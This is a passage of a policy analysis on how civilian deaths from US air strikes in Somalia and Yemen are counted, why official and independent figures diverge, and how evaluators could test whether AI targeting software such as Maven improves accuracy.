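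"More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for accepting blame for one strike, but it can produce inaccurate totals. Suppose officials receive ten reports, each with a 40 percent chance of involving one real civilian death. On average, four of those deaths would be real, but officials would confirm none. If the chance were 60 percent, they would confirm all ten, though on average only six would be real. Undercounting is probably the more common error in Somalia, because strong evidence is scarce in territory that al-Shabaab holds.

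### Databases and field investigations

Airwars starts from local sources. Its researchers collect news reports, social media posts, photographs, official statements and military documents obtained by journalists, then grade each alleged incident.

| Airwars grade | What it requires | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | US forces accept responsibility, or two credible sources report harm and US action nearby is likely or confirmed | 37 | 91–167 |
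| Weak | One source | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, or someone else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

The headline estimate uses only the first row. Adding the weak and contested incidents would raise it to between 233 and 387. The Maven comparison may have included some of these weaker reports, which would explain why its total exceeded Airwars' minimum. The grades also depend on sources being independent, and two news sites that repeat the same rumour are not.

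New America relies more on official announcements and on its own questions to the military. Its *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* reports about 76 combatants and no civilians killed in 14 strikes by early April 2025, according to AFRICOM's assessments. That is a useful record of what officials claimed, but it can't be used to check their claims. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the data on Somalia before 2019, and Airwars then took it over, so when those two agree about an early strike, it is often because they are using the same data.

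Even the number of strikes is uncertain, which makes any figure for deaths per strike uncertain too. AFRICOM's releases in early 2025 often omitted the number of strikes, and New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025) reports that the command gave a figure of ten only when asked. AFRICOM told Army Times (2026) that it had carried out 124 strikes in all of 2025, while FDD's Long War Journal (2026) counts at least 132.

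Field investigations provide the most detail about a single strike. Amnesty International examined five strikes in southern Somalia using witness accounts, satellite images, photographs and interviews with medical staff, and concluded in 2019 that 14 civilians had died. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that AFRICOM stood by its count of zero civilian deaths in more than 100 strikes since 2017. But investigators usually pick strikes because somebody has alleged harm, so their findings don't measure how many civilians an average strike kills.

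### One strike, three official counts

On 1 April 2018, an American drone hit a pickup truck near the Somali town of El Buur. AFRICOM announced that the strike had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later, in *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties*, it changed the count to four militants and two civilians, a woman and a child. In August 2025, in its *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report*, AFRICOM accepted that the strike had killed a third civilian, previously unknown to the command, whom the Department of War describes as a teenage male.

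The Intercept (2023) interviewed the family and obtained the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The strike team had logged the woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, as an adult male, missed her four-year-old daughter, and argued about how many people were in the truck. Mother and daughter ran after the first missile, and the team fired at them again. The investigator mainly blamed time pressure, but found that the team had followed the rules.

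Somali officials told The Intercept that seven people had been in the truck, which matches AFRICOM's latest figures of four militants and three civilians. The officials were unsure whether two of the dead, a poet and a village elder, belonged to al-Shabaab or just had to deal with it. The reported civilian share of deaths in this strike has gone from none to a third to three-sevenths, and it would be five-sevenths if the poet and the elder were civilians.

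The third death should also raise the official national total from five to six. Airwars still listed only two conceded deaths in its entry for the strike, so its official total of five seems to omit the third.

The independent estimate also needs updating. The Guardian (2026) found that American strikes on the town of Jamaame on 15 November 2025 killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. If Airwars had not yet included these deaths in December, its range would rise to 103–179. Neither figure covers 2026. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM had acknowledged 106 strikes that year by 3 December.

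### Errors in both directions

Adult men are the hardest victims to classify. Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept that all military-age males counted as legitimate targets if they were with suspected al-Shabaab members in the group's territory. Under that rule, a farmer who accepted a lift from a suspected member there would be counted as a militant. It is much harder to pass off a dead child as a militant, so official corrections probably miss more men than women and children.

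Armed groups also keep witnesses from speaking. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that al-Shabaab bans smartphones in areas it controls, so few people there can photograph damage from air strikes. One man told the magazine's reporter that after an air strike killed his brother, al-Shabaab accused his village of informing, interrogated him for seven days and shot him in the leg.

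Some strikes never enter the official record. When The Nation investigated in 2018, AFRICOM acknowledged certain strikes only if somebody asked about the exact date. The reporter asked about a suspected strike on 25 July and learned of a different one on 23 July, in another part of Somalia. Many Somali herders don't use the Western calendar, so it is hard for them to give the exact date.

The CIA neither confirms nor denies its strikes. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Guardian investigation into undeclared strikes by the United Arab Emirates from a base it shares with the United States. Observers could miss deaths from those strikes or wrongly attribute them to American forces.

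Independent counts can be too high because strikes are attributed to the wrong force. Several foreign forces operate in Somalia, and in 2024 Airwars added a category for strikes by unidentified ones. False claims can also inflate the counts. AFRICOM says that al-Shabaab has published old or doctored footage and forced residents to report civilian deaths that never happened. Relatives may also deny that a dead man was a fighter out of shame or fear. In Jamaame, every witness told The Guardian that al-Shabaab was not in the town, but people living under the group's broad control may not feel free to say otherwise. That makes their testimony about fighters doubtful, but it doesn't cast doubt on the deaths of eight children there.

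A biased source can also be right. In January 2018, a Somali website that AFRICOM considered sympathetic to al-Shabaab reported that American-backed forces had killed five children and a teacher at an Islamic school. In its internal files, AFRICOM rated the allegation "credible" and blamed al-Shabaab for using human shields. The command had not publicly acknowledged the deaths when The Intercept reported on the files in 2020.

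### How labels change a campaign's apparent precision

Suppose a campaign kills 100 people, of whom 60 belonged to the armed group. The other 40 were civilians, including 20 adult men.

| How observers label the dead | Members | Civilians | Share who were members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Every adult man is a member | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Relatives hide the membership of 20 fighters | 40 | 60 | 40% |

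This share differs from identification precision, because a strike on the right person can also kill his neighbours, but it is often the closest measure that outsiders can calculate. If a force began to presume that men were militants in the month it adopted AI, its reported share could rise from 60 to 80 percent even if exactly the same people died.

When some of the dead are unidentified, the honest solution is to report a range. Suppose investigators establish that 45 of 100 people killed were members of the targeted group and 25 were civilians, but cannot classify the other 30. The share of members is at least 45 percent, if all 30 were civilians, and at most 75 percent, if all 30 were members. A narrower range requires an assumption about the unidentified dead.

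Suppose that a later campaign with AI also kills 100 people, and investigators identify 55 members, 15 civilians and 30 people whose status is unknown. The share who were members is then between 55 and 85 percent. Both ends of that range are ten points higher than in the earlier campaign, but the true change could be anything from a 40-point improvement to a 20-point decline.

How a government labels people before a strike can also determine whether it counts them as civilians. *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* (Loucks, 2026) discusses the American strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, which had killed at least 221 people by September 2026. The Pentagon's report for 2025 lists no civilian casualties from them. But Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress, said officials had told her they did not need to identify the people aboard, only to show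 a connection to a cartel that the government had designated a terrorist organisation. Loucks, a former State Department official who managed counterterrorism aid in East Africa, argues that the count is zero because of how the government had categorised these people, not because it had established who they were.

### Official and independent totals

In July 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence published totals for 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 in places outside areas of active hostilities, such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The government estimated that the strikes had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths, so even the government's highest figure for non-combatants was less than a third of the Bureau's lowest.

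The government attributed the gap to its access to intelligence and to false reports in local media. It also denied treating every military-age man near a target as a combatant. But it gave only totals, without dates or places, so outsiders couldn't work out which strikes accounted for the disagreement.

Official and independent counts are closer for the 2025 bombing of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Pentagon reports 153 civilians killed, Brown University's Costs of War project 208, and Airwars at least 224.

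| Strikes | Official civilian deaths | Independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Outside areas of active hostilities, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | 380–801 (Bureau) |
| Somalia, 2007–2025 | 6 | 91–167 (Airwars) |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 | 208 (Costs of War), at least 224 (Airwars) |

The Yemen figure comes from only three strikes, and officials were still assessing 15 other incidents. Two of the three each killed dozens of people, and deaths on that scale are harder to miss than the one or two in many Somali reports. Nobody from the units involved visited the sites or interviewed witnesses. The Pentagon's report is also inconsistent about a strike in Saada. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses those numbers. If the text is right, the official death toll is 132.

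### What the record leaves out about AI

The Pentagon's tables list the date, place and type of each operation and the number of dead and injured, but not whether AI had any role. A typical 2026 announcement, AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strike Targeting al-Shabaab*, gives the date, the targeted group and the rough location. Researchers would need at least four other facts to evaluate AI-enabled targeting.

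Researchers would first need to know which strikes used AI, and for what. Suppose a system halves the share of strikes that kill civilians, from 20 to 10 percent, but supports only a quarter of strikes. The overall share falls to 17.5 percent. In a campaign of 100 strikes, that means two or three fewer strikes that kill civilians, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. If researchers could separate out the strikes that used AI, they would have a much better chance of detecting the effect.

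Rejected nominations matter just as much. Suppose software nominates 100 people, 60 of them members, and reviewers reject 35 of the non-members and five of the members. The force strikes the remaining 60 people, 55 of whom are members. Someone who saw only the strikes would calculate a precision of 92 percent and credit the software, although its own precision was 60 percent and the reviewers' rejections raised it. A commander who concluded from the higher figure that the reviewers were unnecessary would be making a serious mistake.

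Evaluators also need the score the system gave each target and the threshold in use at the time. Without these, they can't tell whether a rise in errors came from worse software or a lower threshold. Finally, they need to know what human reviewers examined, how long they took, and what anyone learned about the target after the strike.

Hardly any of this is public. Leaks and anonymous officials are the source of most of what outsiders know, including SKYNET's error rates, the 90 percent figure for Lavender and Maven's reported recommendation of the school in Minab.

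### When successes are public and failures are secret

Selective disclosure can mislead people even if every announcement is true. Suppose a force carries out 50 AI-supported strikes, of which 30 succeed. It announces 90 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, so the public hears of 27 successes and two failures, an apparent success rate of 93 percent. If only 20 strikes had succeeded, the public would hear of 18 successes and three failures, an apparent rate of 86 percent. A fall in the true success rate from 60 to 40 percent would therefore lower the apparent rate by only about 7 percentage points.

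American disclosures about AI follow this pattern. Central Command disclosed within weeks that it had used computer vision in the February 2024 strikes on Iraq and Syria, while Maven's role in the disputed Barisha strike stayed secret for more than six years.

AFRICOM has also continued to claim results after it stopped publishing the casualty estimates needed to check them. A year after that change, in April 2026, a spokesperson told Army Times that the command's efforts "continue to degrade" the Islamic State and al-Shabaab. Loucks adds that Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, refused to release even the measures it uses to judge whether the strikes work.

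Critics' evidence is selective too. Reporters investigate a strike that killed a family, but they are unlikely to hear about an attack that a commander cancelled because software detected a playground. Combining official accounts of successes with leaked accounts of failures gives a more complete picture than either alone, but it isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

### The government's reasons

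A Pentagon spokesperson told The Nation that the military limits its announcements because of operational security, the protection of its forces and diplomatic sensitivities. In the El Buur case, AFRICOM said it was withholding details to protect surviving relatives, a reasonable concern where al-Shabaab tortures suspected informers. Loucks, who wants more disclosure, accepts that damage reports can reveal sources and methods. He also notes that if a government names a man it claims to have killed, the group can embarrass it by releasing a recording that shows he is alive.

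These reasons explain some secrecy, but not the change in 2025. AFRICOM's releases in January 2024 gave the number of militants killed and stated whether civilians had died. Those from August 2026 do neither, but they end with the same sentence about protecting operational security. AFRICOM also published 22 quarterly reports on civilian harm, and Loucks knows of none that caused a security problem.

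The case for secrecy about AI targeting is stronger for some facts than for others. If a group learned which phone habits raise a person's score, its members could change those habits. It would gain much less from learning that reviewers had rejected a third of last year's nominations.

### Reporting duties and civilian-harm offices since 2025

AFRICOM's spokesman said in 2025 that shorter releases would be the norm until new policy arrived. According to *AFRICOM Says It Won't Share Info on Casualties in Somalia Strikes*, he promised that the quarterly reports would continue and include any civilian harm. General Michael Langley, then AFRICOM's commander, told Capital FM (2025) that the command was "still very transparent" because anyone could submit an allegation on its website. But the latest quarterly report in AFRICOM's *Civilian Harm Report* covers the period to 30 June 2025. By September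 2026, the next four reports were missing, covering the year with the most intense bombing of Somalia so far.

Those reports were voluntary, but a 2018 law requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress by 1 May each year and to publish the unclassified version at the same time. Loucks says that Congress received the report on 2025 on 10 August 2026, although its findings dated from 1 February, and that the Pentagon did not release it to the public at the same time. Earlier reports were also late, under both the Biden and Trump administrations. An executive order by President Obama separately required the government to publish yearly totals for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, but President Trump revoked that requirement in 2019.

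The offices that would investigate harm have shrunk as well. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed a 2022 plan with 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. Officials then proposed cutting the programme. Staff left, offices stopped work, and the Army ended funding for a civilian harm database due to open that October. None of the objectives was complete by the end-of-September deadline. The Inspector General warned that the department may not comply with a policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance, and the Joint Staff disputed some of the findings.

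The Intercept reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires the Pentagon to run, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one. The center used Maven to help develop a tool that shows commanders where civilians are, and one defence official said this gave civilians better protection.

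Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, an article from an organisation that campaigns for these programmes, describes the result during the war with Iran. Admiral Cooper told senators in May 2026 that Central Command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools. Five days later he said his team had spent the weekend assessing them and had matched only one, the school in Minab, to an American strike.

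## Study designs that could isolate what AI contributes

Even with all the missing records, an evaluator would have to decide what counts as success. American governments have often said they want to defeat or destroy the groups they strike. Sterman (2023) argues in *Endless War Challenges Analysis of Drone Strike Effectiveness* that such aims make it harder to judge whether strikes work.

### Choosing the outcome

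Sterman argues that the United States can't achieve its aim but isn't at risk of losing either, so the war continues whatever the strikes accomplish. He doesn't mean that nobody can check whether a group still exists. But on his account, a finding that attacks fell by a quarter has no bearing on when to stop. Promising only to "degrade" a group doesn't help much, because the government still has to specify a level. If that level is "unable to attack anyone", the aim is again to destroy the group.

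Regan's review of drone research gets around this by assuming seven aims in order of priority, from preventing al-Qaeda attacks inside the United States to preventing attacks by al-Qaeda's affiliates in their own countries. The ranking is useful because a campaign can succeed at the first aim and fail at the last. But Regan is inferring what the government wants, and Sterman objects that the government itself has never clearly set such limits.

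Evaluators can at least choose outcomes that somebody can count, and fix the dates for counting before the software arrives.

| Outcome | What to count | When |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the struck area | Attacks and deaths, by type of target | Weekly for six months, then at two years |
| Attacks elsewhere | The same, in cities and other places where the group operates | The same dates |
| Quality of replacements | Weeks a post stays empty, and the successor's experience | From one month to two years |
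| Recruitment | When captured fighters and deserters say they joined | From six months to three years |
| Civilian harm | People killed, injured or displaced, per strike and in total | Within weeks, with later corrections |

The dates matter because the drone studies found some effects that lasted only a week and others that took months or years to appear.

Measuring five outcomes at four dates gives 20 comparisons. If these were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one looked statistically significant even if the software had no effect. Evaluators should therefore name one main outcome for the group and one for civilians in advance, so that officials can't pick whichever result looks favorable afterward.

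Sterman notes that killing commanders can leave a group with nobody able to negotiate a settlement and make the fighters keep it. This doesn't always happen, since Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months after losing Nasrallah. But attack counts don't capture this effect, so an evaluator should also record whether fighters obey the agreements their leaders make.

### Silent running

In silent running, the software scores real cases as they come in, but nobody sees the scores. Analysts nominate targets as usual. Months later, an evaluator compares the scores and the nominations with what intelligence has since established about each person. The evaluator needs dated scores, the software version behind each one, and all the analysts' nominations, including those that commanders refused. The 1969 pilot of the hamlet score in Vietnam was a silent run.

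The design can show whether the software would have found members sooner or made fewer mistakes, but it has a serious gap because nobody investigates the people whom only the software named. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts and software each nominate 100 people, and that 60 names appear on both lists. Later intelligence confirms that 54 of those 60 are members, as are 28 of the 40 people whom only the analysts named. The analysts' identification precision is therefore 82 percent. The software's could be anything from 54 to 94 percent, depending on how many of the 40 people whom only it named are members.

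To narrow that range, analysts would have to investigate a random sample of the 40 without knowing where the names came from. This takes staff time and puts people who may be innocent under surveillance.

AI agents are harder to test this way. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent can give different answers to the same problem on different runs, so evaluators need to run each case several times. They also describe tools that record everything an agent received from outside, so testers can replay a case later. Even then, an agent that gets no feedback from users may accumulate different memories from one in daily use.

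### Blind review

Blind review can show how people respond to a score, which silent running can't do because nobody sees the score. A panel receives files on a random sample of nominations, some from analysts and some from software, in the same format and with no sign of their origin. The panel judges them all by the same standard. The sample has to include rejected nominations, or the review will mostly measure how well commanders filter.

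The panel could find, for example, that 88 percent of 200 software nominations were correct, compared with 80 percent of 200 from analysts, a difference of eight points with a margin of error of about seven. Samples this large are easier to get from nominations than from strikes, because a targeting system can produce hundreds of nominations in a day and few campaigns produce that many comparable strikes in a year.

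A small addition to the study can measure automation bias. The evaluator mixes in old cases whose answers are now known and shows the software's score to a randomly chosen half of the panel. If reviewers who see a high score approve more of the wrong nominations than reviewers who see no score, the score is misleading them.

Blind review can't catch errors caused by bad data if the panel relies on the same data as the original staff. Reviewers who saw only the military's record of the school in Minab, which listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site, would have approved it as a target. The panel needs evidence the original staff lacked or ignored, such as newer satellite images. The evaluator also has to compare similar targets, because software will look better than analysts if it nominates tanks while they nominate couriers, who are harder to identify.

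### Introducing the software in stages

A military can rarely equip every unit at once, so it can draw lots to decide which units get the software first. An evaluator can then compare the units that have it with those still waiting in the same months. The evaluator needs monthly figures from every unit on nominations, refusals, strikes, available aircraft and civilian harm, starting well before the first installation. Unlike silent running or blind review, this design shows what busy staff do with the software, including whether they use the time it saves to check more carefully or to nominate more people.

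Giving the software to the best units first, rather than by lottery, would spoil the comparison. If units share a map or a target list, those still waiting for the software also benefit from it, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Effects on the armed group are harder to measure than effects on staff, because militants under pressure in one unit's area can move into another's. With only a dozen units, the lottery could also easily put most of the good commanders in one group.

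### Just above and just below the threshold

Where officers send only people who score above a threshold for review, an evaluator can compare people just above the threshold with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the review and what followed from it. Dell and Querubin used the same approach to compare hamlets in Vietnam. The evaluator would need the exact scores, a record of every change to the threshold, and a follow-up investigation of people on both sides of it.

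The simplest and most useful result is the share of people scoring at or just above the threshold who are members. Suppose 90 percent of everyone who scored 70 or higher are members, but only 55 percent of those who scored 70 or 71 are. A commander considering lowering the threshold from 70 to 65 would then know that most of the added names might be wrong, which the commander couldn't learn from the 90 percent average alone.

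The method doesn't measure effects for people with very high scores, who may matter most. It is also invalid if an officer raises a suspect's score from 69 to 70 because he is already convinced of the man's guilt. An unusually large number of scores at exactly 70 would be a warning sign. The method can't easily measure the effect on violence when the scores rate individuals, because one man's death affects his whole group, including the colleague who scored 69. It works better when they rate places.

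### Before and after, under the same rules

Comparing results before and after a military adopts the software is the easiest design and the weakest. It requires the same rules of engagement, similar targets and the same method of counting casualties in both periods. Shabibi's comparison of American strikes in Somalia could not meet the first condition because the rules also changed.

Approving officers can also start applying the rules differently while the text stays the same. An evaluator could check by giving them the same set of old files every few months. If they approved 30 percent in January and 50 percent in June, their standard has loosened. A second theatre that didn't receive the software would help reveal other changes, such as a better satellite.

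Unplanned outages might provide a more convincing comparison. If a faulty cable takes the software down for a day, the outage is unrelated to the state of the war. But staff may spend that day working through the previous day's list, so an outage probably reveals more about speed than about accuracy.

### More strikes or more accurate strikes

A force can use the same software to find more targets or to check the ones it already has. Suppose four similar groups of units use it differently for six months under the same rules. All the figures are invented and are based on an average of two civilians killed per wrong strike and 0.5 per correct strike.

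| Use of the software | Strikes | Correct | Civilians killed | Attacks by the armed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 80 | 54 |
| Checking only | 100 | 90% | 65 | 47 |
| Finding only | 200 | 80% | 160 | 56 |
| Finding and checking | 200 | 90% | 130 | 45 |

Comparing only the top and bottom rows shows that AI doubled the number of strikes and reduced attacks by nine. A supporter could add that civilian deaths per strike fell from 0.8 to 0.65, and a critic could reply that total civilian deaths rose from 80 to 130. These claims are all true, but they don't show which use of the software caused these changes.

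The middle rows show the effects of better checking and more strikes separately. Better checking reduced attacks by seven with no extra strikes. Doubling the strikes added two attacks at 80 percent accuracy and prevented two at 90 percent. The force could have had most of the reduction in attacks with half the strikes and half the civilian deaths.

### The ethics of experiments

An evaluator can vary how potential targets are reviewed instead of varying the use of force. Critics are right that strikes should not be assigned at random, because each strike needs its own legal and moral justification, and the need for a comparison group can't provide one.

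A lottery could assign an extra independent reviewer to half of all proposed strikes. Every strike would still go through the usual checks, so no one would have less protection than before. If the extra reviewers cancelled many strikes that later proved mistaken, the military would learn that its usual checks miss such errors, and the study would have prevented deaths.

The objection to withholding a safeguard from the other half is strong if there are enough reviewers for everyone. If there are not, assigning them by lottery is at least as fair as most ways of rationing them, and the evaluator can stop the lottery as soon as the answer is clear. The Swedish breast-screening trial tested a new form of review on similar reasoning, but its subjects were patients who stood to benefit, and people living under drones have not agreed to take part in a trial.

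This restriction limits what an experiment can test. In the invented example, a lottery could properly decide who gets the checking software but not who carries out twice as many strikes. Commanders would set the tempo for their own reasons, leaving the evaluator with weaker comparisons. A good experiment can therefore measure the effect of accuracy, but mostly not the effect of tempo, about which armed forces make their boldest claims. A staggered introduction comes closest to testing tempo, but if the software raises the number of strikes, then the lottery indirectly does too. Applying the same limit on strikes to all units would avoid that.

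### Too few strikes

If 20 percent of strikes harm civilians and new software cuts that to 10 percent, an evaluator would need about 200 strikes with the software and 200 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. At the pace of American strikes in Somalia in 2025, that many strikes would take more than three years. Detecting a cut to 15 percent would require about 900 of each, which would take nearly fifteen years.

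The usual answer to small samples is to pool data from several years and theatres. This is worth doing, with the rules for combining the data fixed in advance, but the software will change several times in three years. Richard and colleagues sensibly suggest that test evidence should expire under specified conditions, though this limits how much data can be pooled. For questions about accuracy, a better solution is to use nominations as the unit of analysis. Questions about armed groups may have no solution, because there are few groups to study and better records would not change that.

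### Secrecy and outside access

Armed forces also object that publishing results helps the enemy. Evaluators with security clearances could see everything, give Congress their full findings immediately, and publish rounded error rates two years later, when those rates would describe an obsolete version of the system. The published rates would be of limited use to the public if the war were over by then, so Congress shouldn't have to wait.

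The Pentagon has long worked roughly this way with other weapons. Senator Warren's office (2026) says Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals that included failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The law requires DOT&E to produce an unclassified version of its annual report. In a public summary on missile defence, DOT&E described what the systems had achieved and kept further findings for a classified report.

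That model is now much weaker. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, shows that DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Its authorised civilian posts fell from a total of 89 in May 2025 to 30 the next month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The watchdog group POGO reports that on July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, citing operational security. The files were still on the website in mid-August, so an adversary who had saved the addresses could still read them.

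Outside analysts have also had access to the raw data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit, manages the Pentagon's test data and supported DOT&E until the 2025 reorganisation ended its contract staff's work there. DOT&E's staff then had no access to the data for about two months, according to Senator Warren's office. An evaluation of AI should not depend on a single contractor's copy of the data.

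Inspectors general are better placed, because the law entitles them to the people and records they need. In February 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general completed its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. The public entry lists one open recommendation, whose content is classified. In June, the office began its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* to check what the agency has done about that recommendation. By contrast, the office published the evaluation of the civilian-harm programme with redactions, so a report that contains secrets can still be published in part.

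Inspectors usually examine whether staff followed procedures. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* describes a review of whether those strikes followed the six-phase targeting cycle. Following all six phases does not mean a strike achieved anything. Just Security also reports doubts about the political independence of the inspector general's office since the administration dismissed the previous inspector general in 2025.

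A recent act of Congress could lead to better tests. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires the Pentagon to complete a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 1, 2027, and to use it on all major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The framework must include testing procedures, which could include silent running and blind review. But the law doesn't mention effects on civilians or armed groups, and it requires briefings to Congress rather than publication. The chief digital and AI officer is in charge of writing the framework, and the current officer, Cameron Stanley, is among Maven's most prominent advocates. According to Lawfare, the same act requires each intelligence agency to track the efficacy and safety of its AI systems.

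Academics have usually had to wait for declassification. The studies of the surge, al-Qaeda's letters and the Vietnamese hamlets all relied on records that were years or decades old. The US Census Bureau gives quicker access to other sensitive data by letting approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms and checking their results before release.

All of these studies were possible because somebody had kept the records. A commander can save every score, threshold, software version and rejected nomination now without revealing anything to the enemy, and someone may later be able to use those records to find out whether the software worked.
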